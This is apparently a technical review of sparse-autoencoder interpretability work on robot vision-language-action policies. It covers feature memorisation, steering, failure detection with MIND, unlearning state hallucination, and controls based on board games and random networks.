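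These examples show that the statistics measure how broadly a feature fires, which isn't quite the same as memorisation. The researchers calculated them on demonstrations from the policies' training datasets. A feature that fires in one kitchen might encode a single memorised demonstration, or it might respond to anything that looks like that kitchen. New recordings in the same kitchen, with the objects rearranged, would help distinguish these possibilities.

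The SAE's input may also favour scene features. Most of the tokens at a timestep come from image patches, and the background barely changes during an episode, so an average over all the tokens probably contains a large, steady component for the scene. The SAE needs features to reconstruct that component even if the policy doesn't use it to choose movements. Swann and colleagues trained an SAE on an image encoder that had not been trained on robot data, and its features lacked the bursts at particular events. But they don't report what share of those features the classifier would label as memorised, which would be a useful baseline for the 98%.

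They also used the classifier to track π0.5 during fine-tuning on DROID. The median probability that a feature was general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 steps to 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 with knowledge insulation, a technique meant to protect what the backbone learned before robot training. The direction of these differences fits the idea that fine-tuning encourages memorisation, but they are small for a classifier based on 30 labels.

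In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) reuse the four statistics and add three about the future. They want to compare VLAs with world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. One new statistic is the share of the variation in the robot's next few actions that a feature's current value explains. They divide general features into "reactive" ones, which describe the present, and "predictive" ones. They report the clearest predictive structure in models that predict the future scene before choosing an action. But robot movements are smooth, so a feature that tracks the current movement will also predict the next one. Comparing each feature with a prediction based only on the current action would show whether the feature adds any information about the future.

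### Hovering over an object and skipping the grasp

Swann and colleagues used steering to test the names of two general features in layer 5 of the LIBERO backbone. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to every token's activation, from the tenth timestep to the end of the episode.

Feature F128 normally fires when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. When the researchers steered with it, the arm approached the object and hovered above it without picking it up. Feature F1902 fires while the robot carries an object, and steering with it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. In one episode the arm ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

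Each feature was tested on three tasks. Two of them, moving a bowl from a drawer to a plate and putting a can of soup in a basket, were used for both features. If strong steering merely prevented the robot from grasping, both features should have caused the same failure on those two tasks. Instead, the arm hovered over the object with one feature and went to the destination with the other.

"Close to the destination" seems a better description of F1902, which Swann and colleagues call "transport", than "carrying an object". Its activation rises as the robot nears the destination, and steering sent the arm there with nothing in the gripper.

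The evidence is still limited. The researchers describe what happened but don't report how many attempts they made or how often each behaviour occurred. They chose the two features from 32 general ones and acknowledge that many features with clear firing patterns had weak or unpredictable effects. Steering with memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes seemed to replay a learned movement. All the steering took place in simulation, although *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites the work as also steering which object a real robot chose when it had no instruction.

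Some features can't affect a robot's movement, even if they match an event perfectly. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) steered with random features from the last layer of π0.5's backbone, and the arm's path didn't change. They explain that π0.5 discards this layer's final output.

### Features that change at key moments

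Swann and colleagues looked for features with a suggestive firing pattern and then compared them with the video. Jin and colleagues first found the important moments in an episode without using the SAE, then looked for features whose activation changes at those moments. This resembles the concept-first search in Evo 2, except that the labels come from the robot's movements.

Their method first simplifies the path of the robot's hand. It keeps as few points as possible while ensuring that straight lines between them stay within a set distance of the real path. These points tend to mark changes in the movement, such as the end of an approach. The method then groups moments from different episodes of a task that have similar camera images, robot states and progress through the episode. It drops any group that appears in fewer than half of the episodes.

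Each remaining group is an event, and a feature scores highly if it spikes, switches on or switches off at that event. Before scoring a feature, the method subtracts its average around the event, so a feature that stays on throughout an episode, such as a scene feature, would score poorly. The method can't detect events that leave the hand's path unchanged, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

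To test whether high-scoring features matter, Jin and colleagues scaled them up or down while the policy ran, leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place as Stevens and colleagues did for images. They compared these features with others strongly active near events or throughout the task, and with random live features. On OpenVLA, the event features had the largest effects, and changing a single one could measurably lower the robot's success rate. In π0.5, the backbone barely responded to changes in single features, but the action expert was so sensitive that the policy collapsed under almost every method of choosing features except random selection.

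The OpenVLA result supports the method because how well a feature matched an event predicted its importance better than its strength alone did. The result is weaker evidence that any particular feature is named correctly. A robot can fail to move a bowl for many reasons, so a lower success rate after removing a "release" feature doesn't show that the feature represents releasing. Jin and colleagues note that some interventions changed the robot's movements in ways that success rates didn't capture, and call for finer measurements.

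A difference in method may explain why π0.5's backbone responded weakly to Jin and colleagues' intervention, while Swann and colleagues made the arm hover by steering the same backbone. Jin and colleagues multiplied a feature's current value, so a feature that was off stayed off. Swann and colleagues added a fixed amount at every token, whether or not the feature was active. Forcing a feature on can have a large effect even if its normal effect is small, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

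Before changing any features, Jin and colleagues checked whether each policy still worked when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. Small errors can change which of the 256 values OpenVLA selects, and the robot often barely moved. The next images were almost the same, so the policy received no new input that would help it recover. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded at least 95% of the time in every layer tested. Variance explained is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE has kept the information a robot needs.

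### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues set a stricter standard. They looked for features that are more active in tasks involving a concept than in other tasks, favouring those that fire often. But they counted a feature as a mechanism only if changing it had the expected effect on the robot's behaviour. They trained over 520 SAEs on five VLAs and named 79 concepts, many of which appear in several models.

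When they removed one feature at a time, the removal had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. They suggest that the models spread each concept over several features. At most depths of π0.5's action expert, however, at least 40% of the removals lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. This agrees with the sensitivity that Jin and colleagues found. The sensitivity also makes the names of the action expert's features harder to test, because if removing almost any feature makes the robot fail, the failure is weak evidence of what that feature represents.

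Grant and colleagues also compared SAEs that process each token separately with SAEs trained on averages. When they replaced the activations in π0.5 with the SAE's reconstruction, the success rate was 81% with separate tokens and 3% with averages. This doesn't invalidate the features Swann and colleagues found, because the two studies used averaging differently. Grant and colleagues averaged the tokens for the 50 planned movements, which need to differ from one another, while Swann and colleagues mainly averaged image tokens and never replaced activations with reconstructions. Averaging may still hide features. Swann and colleagues found fewer than ten general features per layer when they kept text tokens separate, whereas the developers of MIND, a method for monitoring robots, claim that training on individual tokens yields more general features.

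In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced whole activations instead of single features. They argue that steering one feature can't show whether a policy aims for an object or replays a path to where the object was in training, because the object is usually in the same place. F128, for instance, might represent "above the bowl" or "above the place where the bowl usually is". They therefore recorded the activations of two late layers of the action expert during task A, then inserted them while the robot was given the scene and instruction for task B.

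In 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5's movements were closer to those for task A 99.6% of the time, excluding near-ties. The rate was 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5. Random directions of the same size did not make π0.5 follow task A. In 50 trials on a real arm, the researchers moved task A's object by 10 to 15 centimetres after recording, and the arm went to the old position every time.

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies run "coordinate-bound" motor programs, and that this is why they often fail when objects move slightly. The replay experiment shows that the late activations contain enough position information to direct the arm. But replaying them would also send the arm to the old place if the policy worked out the object's position afresh from every image, because the recorded activations would still contain the old position. Without the inserted activations, the real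 robot went to the object's new position. The failures that other researchers report when objects move are therefore better evidence of memorised positions than the replay is.

### One feature or a region of space

Features for position are also hard to name, because position varies continuously. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports that SAE features divide the space around the robot into regions, much as other SAE features divided the angles of a curve. The study compares SAEs with the block method of Fel and colleagues, in which a group of directions can represent the whole range of positions. Both were trained on about 52 million separate token activations from the VLA MolmoAct2, far more than the earlier studies used.

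In one test, two objects lay at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction named one of them. The researchers searched for the smallest set of features that would redirect the planned movement to the other object, then tested that set on 52 new comparisons. In a late layer, one SAE feature was enough on average, and it reproduced 98% of the effect of replacing the activations. A single block reproduced nearly 100%.

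In an earlier layer that processes the images, the SAE reproduced 97% of the effect with about 36 features, and the standard block method reproduced 85% with about 20 blocks. Each block has three directions, so 20 blocks contain about 60 directions, although the study presents the lower count as an advantage for blocks. On this test, SAEs trained on more data steered the robot's plans well, but the test measured only the planned movement, not whether the robot then picked up the object.

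### Choosing actions by their features

If some features are active when a robot does well, one could use them as a reward, choosing the actions that activate them most. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tests this idea in simulation on a robot policy, Octo. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimise for it.

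The SAE features looked promising at first because they varied with the task and its stage and, in a small pilot, were associated with success. The researchers then had the policy generate several candidate movement sequences and chose the one with the highest SAE reward, without further training. They ran each method from the same four random seeds, which fix an episode's starting conditions.

| Method | Successes in four seeds |
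|---|---|
| Octo without changes | 4 |
| The researchers' manual sampler | 3 |
| Highest SAE reward | 1 |
| Random choice of movements | 1 |
| Reward from random features | 1 |

The chosen movements scored much higher on the SAE reward than random ones did, so the selection worked as intended, but it didn't help the robot succeed. Choosing at random did equally badly, so the SAE reward may simply have failed to improve on an arbitrary choice, rather than harming the robot's performance.

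Four seeds are too few to establish much more than that. With one success in four, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 1% to 81%. Octo succeeded on all four seeds and the SAE method on one, so they differed on three. If the two methods were equally good, all three of those seeds would favour the same method a quarter of the time. The comparison may also favour the unchanged policy if the researchers chose these seeds because it succeeded on them. They would need roughly 60 seeds per method to distinguish reliably between success rates of 25% and 50%.

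## Detecting anomalies and failures in robots

Choosing movements by their SAE features didn't make Octo more successful, but features might still help people notice when an attempt is going wrong. Researchers have proposed two very different methods for this under the name "sparse autoencoder". One reconstructs torque signals from the robot's joints and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. The other, MIND, trains an SAE on the activations of the policy that controls the robot, and is meant to explain failures as well as detect them.

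### Anomalies without failures, and failures without anomalies

An anomaly is anything that differs from the recordings of normal operation, while a failure is an attempt that doesn't achieve the task. They often coincide, for example when the robot hits something, but either can occur without the other.

In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary autoencoders on force, position and speed readings from three industrial tasks. The autoencoders learned to reconstruct normal readings, so a large reconstruction error suggests something unusual. The AUROC was above 0.99 for detecting a person pushing the arm during plug insertion, but only 0.52, hardly better than guessing, for detecting a missing screw, which makes the screwing task fail.

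During polishing, the AUROC for detecting the wrong sandpaper was 0.14, meaning that faulty runs usually scored as more normal than normal runs. Grambow and colleagues attribute this to the large variation in forces during normal polishing. In live use, changes in the robot's starting pose caused false alarms. The network's reconstruction errors also did not reliably indicate the cause of a fault. When a part was out of place, the signals that the network reconstructed badly were often unrelated to the position of the robot's hand.

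### Sparse MAF-AAE

Kang, You and colleagues (2025), in *A real-time anomaly detection method for robots*, introduced Sparse MAF-AAE, a sparse masked autoregressive flow-based adversarial autoencoder. They trained it on recordings of 948 normal runs of an arm picking up cans from a conveyor belt, then tested it on 419 normal runs and 755 runs with one of 12 kinds of fault.

The network receives short windows of 12 torque signals, two from each of six joints. It turns each window into a code and tries to rebuild the signals from it. If E is the sum of the absolute errors, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that sum on normal data, then

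anomaly score = (E − μ) / σ

For example, if normal windows have an average error of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a window with an error of 16 scores 3. The alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold the user chooses.

The word "sparse" refers to an L1 penalty, but the printed formula applies it to the encoder's weights:

penalty = λ Σ |w|

An SAE for interpretability penalises the numbers in the code, whereas Kang and colleagues penalise the weights. Their penalty removes the same connections for every input, so a number in the code could depend on a single torque sensor and still be non-zero in every window. The encoder also adds random noise to the code, which makes exact zeros very unlikely. Kang and colleagues describe the penalty as activating only a few hidden units, but nothing in the formula requires this. They measured the benefit of sparsity by comparing the network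 with a version that has a smaller code, which doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

At 100 readings per second, Sparse MAF-AAE reached an average AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.843 for MVT-Flow, the best earlier method on this dataset. At 50 readings per second, the scores were 0.871 and 0.774. The paper reports these gains as 4.96% and 9.75%, but they are percentage points. The advantage was largest for collisions with light objects such as foam and cardboard, where the scores were 0.874 and 0.677.

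Sparse MAF-AAE did worse than MVT-Flow on miscommutation, a motor fault, scoring 0.759 against 0.910. Kang and colleagues suggest that this fault has no direct relationship with torque. But MVT-Flow used the same torque signals, so those signals must contain useful information about the fault. When both methods received all 130 of the robot's signals, Sparse MAF-AAE fell to 0.773 and MVT-Flow rose to 0.918. Sparse MAF-AAE therefore suits robots with few sensors, as its developers intended, but isn't better in general.

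All of this evidence concerns detection accuracy. Nobody labeled the features in the sparse code. The input comes from the joints, so the alarm would respond the same way to any controller that produced the same torques. The results therefore don't show what a robot policy represents.

### How MIND names features

MIND, short for Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis, comes from Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They applied it to OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, another policy with a separate action expert. It names features as follows:

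1. Record the policy's activations during successful and failed episodes, and train an SAE with an L1 penalty on every token separately. For OpenVLA, the SAE expands the 4,096 coordinates of layer 20 into 16,384 features, of which about 50 are on for each token.
2. Fix a list of concepts before examining any feature. State concepts, such as "bowl grasped", describe the situation, and decision concepts, such as "gripper closing next", describe the coming movement. The simulator labels every frame.
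3. Give a feature a name if it has fired at least 50 times with a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.05. If several concepts qualify, choose the one with the highest recall.
4. Test the name on held-out episodes with the same requirements. The firings must also come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one of them.

Step 4 makes this stricter than naming a feature from its strongest examples, but the recall requirement is very low. Suppose a concept is true for 1,000 tokens, and a feature fires on 60 tokens, 55 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.92 and its recall is 0.055, so it passes despite missing 945 of the tokens where the concept is true.

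Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to several alternatives. On OpenVLA, between 28 and 59 features per group of tasks kept their names when objects started in new positions. No coordinates, neurons, random directions or features of an SAE trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA did. No names remained when the researchers shuffled the concept labels. The table gives the number of concepts with at least one valid name for the other two policies. For LingBot-VLA, it includes SAEs from two random starts and the better of two results for coordinates, one from testing positive values and one from testing negative values.

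| Policy and task | SAE features | Coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 37–39 | 29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 16–23 | 14 | 12 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |
| π0.5 backbone, real stove task | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 backbone, real cup task | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The SAE does best in every row, but random directions do surprisingly well on LingBot-VLA. Ahmed and colleagues explain that many directions in an action expert already follow the movement it produces. This was even clearer in the real robot's action expert. For concepts that hold for all action tokens at once, such as an open hand, more than 3,000 random directions passed the naming rule on each task. The researchers counted these concepts separately and left them out of the results above.

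The names were also fairly stable. Two SAEs trained on OpenVLA from different random starts shared 81% to 83% of their named features, and 73% had the same name in both.

### From features to an alarm

At every step, MIND records five numbers for each named feature: whether it is on, the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was on, and how often it has recently switched on or off. An alarm combines all these numbers into one score:

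s = w₀ + Σ wⱼzⱼ

Here zⱼ is one of the recorded numbers and wⱼ is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights to distinguish frames in successful episodes from frames recorded after an attempt had gone wrong. The alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. They set this threshold so that about 5% of the successful training episodes would cause a false alarm.

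Because the score is a sum, it is easy to see which features raised it. Write z̄ⱼ for the average of zⱼ in successful episodes and s̄ for the resulting score. Then

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

A concept's contribution is the sum of the terms for all features with that name. The concepts with the largest contributions are called the "responsible concepts". A language model then turns the record into a short note about what went wrong.

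### The gripper that closes too early

Suppose a robot has to put a black bowl on a plate, but its gripper closes before it reaches the bowl. Someone watching can't tell whether the policy located the bowl incorrectly or timed the grasp incorrectly. If it located the bowl incorrectly, the feature for "gripper near the bowl" should be on while the gripper is still too far away. If that feature is off and the one for "gripper closing next" is on, MIND classifies the failure as a timing error.

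The table splits the score for such a case, using invented numbers and one recorded number per concept.

| Concept | Weight | Usual value | Value now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Bowl grasped | −3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Gripper near the bowl | −1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The score is 2.5 above its usual value, and the missing grasp accounts for almost half of the difference. The arithmetic is exact, but it explains why the alarm went off, which may not be why the robot failed. A missing grasp would raise the score in the same way whether the policy misjudged the position or the bowl slipped.

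In a real episode with this task, the alarm went off 32 steps after the attempt went wrong. The largest contribution to the alarm, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but were inactive here. MIND combines these into one item instead of listing them by concept. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30%, and a forward movement contributed 13%.

The diagnosis of an early decision also depends on "gripper near the bowl" being off, and when a concept's features stay off, MIND reports that the policy did not represent it. But the features only need a recall of 0.05, so they could easily be off for another reason. Several features often share a name, so together they may miss much less than each one alone. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues report that the combined features have a median precision of 0.88 to 1.00 per concept, but they don't report the combined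 recall, which matters more here. A probe trained to recognise "gripper near the bowl" would be a useful check. On the real robot, probes could read every concept from the activations, including those for which the SAE had no valid name.

Another weakness of the record is that it includes weak firings that may not fit the feature's name, like those of the Arabic feature in the small language model. In step 3, the researchers try several firing thresholds, up to 30% of a feature's maximum, and the name applies only at the chosen threshold. But the alarm counts a feature as on whenever its value is above zero.

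### Steering with and against the name

To test whether the policy uses these features, Ahmed and colleagues fixed them at 1.5 times their maximum throughout an episode, a much smaller multiple than the ten used in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. They ran OpenVLA on a task they had not used to train or name the features, and counted the steps on which the arm moved in the named direction.

Steering worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts. For these 12, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from 0–25% to at least 92%, and after 20 steps the arm was usually 10 to 22 centimetres from where it would have been without steering. Fixing other features at the same multiple of their maximum, or adding a random vector of equal size, never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points. The other two concepts were both for moving down, and their shares rose from 34%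 to 68% and from 35% to 54%.

This is good evidence, with better controls than most steering experiments on robots. However, the 14 concepts cover only seven movements, because several movements appear in more than one group of tasks. When no feature had a valid name for a movement, the researchers used the feature that matched it best, provided its precision was above one half, so some of the features may have failed the naming test.

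In π0.5, fixing a named feature at a high value moved the arm along the expected axis but in the opposite direction. The feature predicted movement in the positive x direction with high precision, but fixing it reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when random features were fixed. Fixing another feature, which pointed towards negative x but matched it far too poorly to be named, raised the share of positive x steps to 100% and reduced the success rate from 100% to zero.

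Ahmed and colleagues say that the name "Decision to move in the positive x direction" is correct and that the arm moves the opposite way because of how π0.5 encodes its decisions. To support this, they computed which change to the activations would move the arm in each direction. All nine named features that they tested pointed somewhat against the change that would produce the named movement, and so did four probes trained with labels, so the SAE did not cause the reversal. But they also say that steering confirms a name when the output changes as the name predicts. Steering this feature moved the arm the opposite way, so the name is a poor one.

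π0.5 plans a movement by correcting a random draft step by step, which suggests an explanation, though it is speculative. Suppose the draft moves 3 centimetres to the right and the correct movement is 5, so the action expert should add 2. If the feature represents the draft, raising it could make the draft seem to move 6 centimetres to the right, and the expert would subtract 1. The feature would predict the final movement well, because the draft gets close to it, and steering would still push the arm the wrong way. On the real robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that the activations in the last step partly copy the nearly finished movement. Steering at the first step, when the draft is still random, would help test this explanation.

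### Detecting failures

Ahmed and colleagues trained a comparison alarm on the full activations to find out how much information the named features lose. The table gives the AUROC over whole episodes and, in brackets, the share of successful episodes that caused a false alarm.

| Policy and task | Full activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
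| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| π0.5, real stove task | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, real cup task | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

For simulated π0.5, the difference between 0.991 and 0.988 is well within the statistical uncertainty. The paper emphasises that the named features caused half as many false alarms, but that is about three instead of five in 88 successful episodes. They also detected 99% of failures instead of 95%, and the median alarm came 10 steps instead of 25 after the attempt went wrong.

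The most accurate alarms aren't the easiest to explain. The 0.991 comes from a version based on decision trees, so the exact split into concepts doesn't apply to it. On OpenVLA's Object and Goal tasks, a variant that also includes a tree raised the AUROC to 0.93 and 0.97, but its score isn't a simple sum either.

Failed episodes also tend to last longer, so an alarm might only track elapsed time. Ahmed and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm when an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of the successful ones. It responded 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while the alarm using named features took 10 to 28. This is good evidence that the features detect something about the failure itself, but not that their names are accurate, since the feature alarm would give the same scores if someone swapped the names. Training the feature alarm on an equal number of unnamed features would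 show whether named features detect failures better.

The main alarms did not clearly beat chance on the real robot. Their 95% confidence intervals were 0.44 to 0.95 for the stove task and 0.33 to 0.86 for the cups, similar to those for the full activations. There were only 19 stove attempts and 22 cup attempts, but the named features still worked well on OpenVLA with equally few episodes. Ahmed and colleagues therefore attribute the weak results to the recordings, because the operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds. Averaging three alarms worked better on the stove task, reaching 0.84 and detecting 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in eight successful attempts. The researchers had specified this version in advance, but they highlighted it because it did best, so the figure is probably somewhat too high.

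### Explaining failures

The language model's notes mostly agree with the record. On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and movement matched the features. But this only shows that the model read the record correctly. The notes gave the same type of failure as the simulator in 15 of 48 cases, while a simple rule applied to the same record did so in 16. On simulated π0.5, the notes gave the right type for 33% of the detected failures and the rule for 36%.

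Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the list of concepts is too limited because it leaves out stages of the task that would distinguish one type of failure from another. This is plausible and would explain why a good alarm gives poor explanations. An alarm can detect that the features look unusual without having the right names for them, which an explanation needs.

The simulator can check whether the robot dropped the bowl, but not whether the cause was an error in the policy's estimate of the bowl's position or a command to close the gripper too early. Researchers could test this part of the diagnosis by deliberately causing each kind of failure. In some episodes, they could alter the camera image so that the bowl seems closer, and in others, they could push the activations along a probe's direction for closing the gripper. If MIND can distinguish the two causes, the "gripper near the bowl"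 feature should be on too early only in the episodes with altered images.

### Are most features memorised?

Ahmed and colleagues dispute Swann and colleagues' conclusion that most robot features are memorised. They argue that this conclusion results from averaging tokens and naming features by eye, and that training on separate tokens and testing the names on new episodes yields many general features.

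Their best evidence that feature names carry over to other tasks is that some OpenVLA names also held on a task they had kept out of training and naming. For π0.5 in simulation, they used only one task from each group and moved the objects around, so those names may not carry over. A feature that fires in five episodes of one task can pass MIND's test and still count as memorised under Swann and colleagues' classifier.

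The proportions are also closer than the objection implies. The 28 to 59 OpenVLA features that kept their names at new starting positions are at most 0.4% of the 16,384 in the dictionary. Swann and colleagues classified about 0.5% of the live OpenVLA features in one layer as general. MIND finds more of these features, but its dictionary is much larger. MIND can only name features that match a concept on its list, so many of the unnamed ones could also be general.

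Ahmed and colleagues haven't tested their explanation, because they did not train an SAE on averaged tokens for comparison. To settle the question, researchers would need to train two SAEs on the same recordings, layer and dictionary size, one with averaging and one without. They could reduce each token-level feature to its highest value at every timestep, then apply the classifier and MIND's naming rule to both SAEs on tasks and scenes absent from their training data. The comparison should include several policies, because Grant and colleagues found that averaging action tokens ruined π0.5's performance but made little difference to SmolVLA's.

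### Acting as if the object were in the gripper

A robot sometimes closes its gripper on empty air, moves to the destination and opens the gripper there. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this state hallucination, because the policy acts as if it had achieved something it hasn't. They looked for SAE features linked to this behaviour in OpenVLA and π0.5 and tried to suppress them.

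They trained TopK SAEs on separate image tokens and averaged each feature's activation within regions such as the gripper or the target object. For every episode, they took the feature's highest value over time. They then compared the averages for three groups: failures with hallucination (H), failures without it (N) and successes without it (S). Their score for choosing the features to suppress simplifies to

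score = 2.5H − 1.5S − N

A feature with averages of 3, 2 and 1 for H, N and S scores 7.5 − 1.5 − 2 = 4. Including the failures without hallucination is a good choice because a feature that fires equally in every failed attempt would otherwise rank too high.

Lee and colleagues suppressed the features by retraining the policy, not by changing activations while it ran. They chose five feature-region pairs linked to hallucination and five linked to success. They then trained a small set of added weights to weaken the first group in failed episodes and strengthen the second in successful ones. The table gives the share of episodes with each outcome. Gradient ascent, the comparison method, trains the policy to make its recorded movements in failed episodes less likely.

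| Policy and method | Any hallucination | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, original | 70% | 26% |
| OpenVLA, gradient ascent | 84% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, features suppressed | 44% | 58% |
| π0.5, original | 40% | 42% |
| π0.5, gradient ascent | 60% | 5% |
| π0.5, features suppressed | 23% | 54% |

On a real robot, success without hallucination rose by an average of 20 percentage points over the two policies. These are large improvements, but gradient ascent is a weak comparison because it nearly destroyed both policies. Lee and colleagues don't report results for retraining with randomly chosen features. Part of the gain may also come from strengthening five features linked to success. Without that step, hallucination still fell to 37% on average, compared with 55% for the original policies and 34% for the full method. The choice of features seems to matter, since choosing them with a simpler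 score gave a hallucination rate of 40%.

It is less clear that the suppressed features represent a false belief. State hallucination is defined only by what the robot does, and the features might respond to unusual lighting or backgrounds that make such mistakes more likely. A feature that normally means "object grasped" but also fires when the gripper is empty would be better evidence.

In MIND's stove task, features for holding the lid fired briefly in attempts where the robot never grasped it. Ahmed and colleagues treat these firings as a source of confusion for the notes, but the policy may have wrongly represented the lid as being in its hand, in which case the features tracked the policy correctly. MIND's precision test can't distinguish this from a feature misfiring, because its labels describe the world and not what the policy represents. The test could therefore reject a feature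 that accurately reflects the policy's mistakes. Removing the feature while the hand is empty would help to distinguish the two cases. If the robot then went back for the lid, the firing had probably contributed to it carrying on without the lid.

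## Controls for every domain: known answers, untrained networks and repeated training

A feature's name can fit new data even if the feature reflects only the structure of the inputs or an accident of the SAE's training. Researchers can check for this by studying a model of a world whose state they know exactly, by training an SAE on an untrained network, or by retraining the SAE from a different random start. All three controls work much the same way for text, images, DNA and robots.

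### Chess and Othello

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a model of ordinary text ought to represent. For a model of a board game, researchers can come closer to one. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, not board positions, but predicting legal moves requires keeping track of the pieces. The chess model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time.

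The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 or 8,192 features on the residual stream, which has 512 coordinates. They then listed every fact of the form "there is a white knight on f3". With 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, chess has 768 such facts, while Othello has 128. They used two scores:

- Coverage takes the feature with the highest F1 for each fact and averages these F1 values over all the facts.
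- Reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find features that indicate a fact with a precision of at least 0.95. In 1,000 other games, it predicts the fact whenever any of those features is on, then calculates the F1 for the whole board.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
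| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Probes trained with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The large difference between the first two rows shows that the SAE features depend on what the networks learned. Coverage is probably much lower than reconstruction because the SAE splits many facts among several features. Reconstruction combines these features, much as Klotz and colleagues did for bird attributes, while coverage uses only the best single feature for each fact.

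The SAE scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best from a large collection of SAEs. The reconstruction formula, as printed, also picks the best firing threshold for each test position, which requires knowing the true board. The probes still scored higher, so the activations contain information about the board that the features do not capture.

Even in chess, researchers know the board but not how the network represents it. Karvonen and colleagues found that features usually track facts such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". They therefore used only activations from just before White's move, when the two descriptions mean the same thing. If they had tested for fixed colours on every move, a good feature would have looked unreliable.

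### Nameable features in random networks

A network with random weights gave very poor results on board games, but the same control gave a different result for text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another version was the model before training.

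They also needed a control that should fail, so they kept the trained weights but gave the model a new random vector every time a word appeared. Two occurrences of "bridge" therefore got unrelated vectors.

The researchers scored the features with a variant of automated naming in which a language model reads a feature's description and judges whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones where the feature fired. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the version with random word vectors scored close to guessing. The SAE also often explained a similar share of the variance in trained and random networks. The naming scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues on a single-layer model.

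The structure of text may explain much of this. Most words and concepts are absent from any given sentence, so the input is already sparse. Write the vector for a word as x = Dz, where z is a sparse code and the columns of D are directions. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

A random layer changes the directions but leaves the sparse code z unchanged. An SAE may therefore find a feature for "bridge" in the layer's output, and a language model can name it correctly, but this doesn't show that the network learned anything about bridges.

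Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random nonlinear network can make its output look sparser than its input. They leave open whether random networks mainly preserve the structure of the text or add structure of their own.

One measure did distinguish the networks. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the token entropy is

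H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

A feature that fires only on "bridge" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to ideas that many words can express. Entropy tended to stay low in the random networks, except in the version with random word vectors, where it was high because features fired on unrelated words. High entropy therefore suggests an abstract feature only if the feature also has a name that predicts when it fires.

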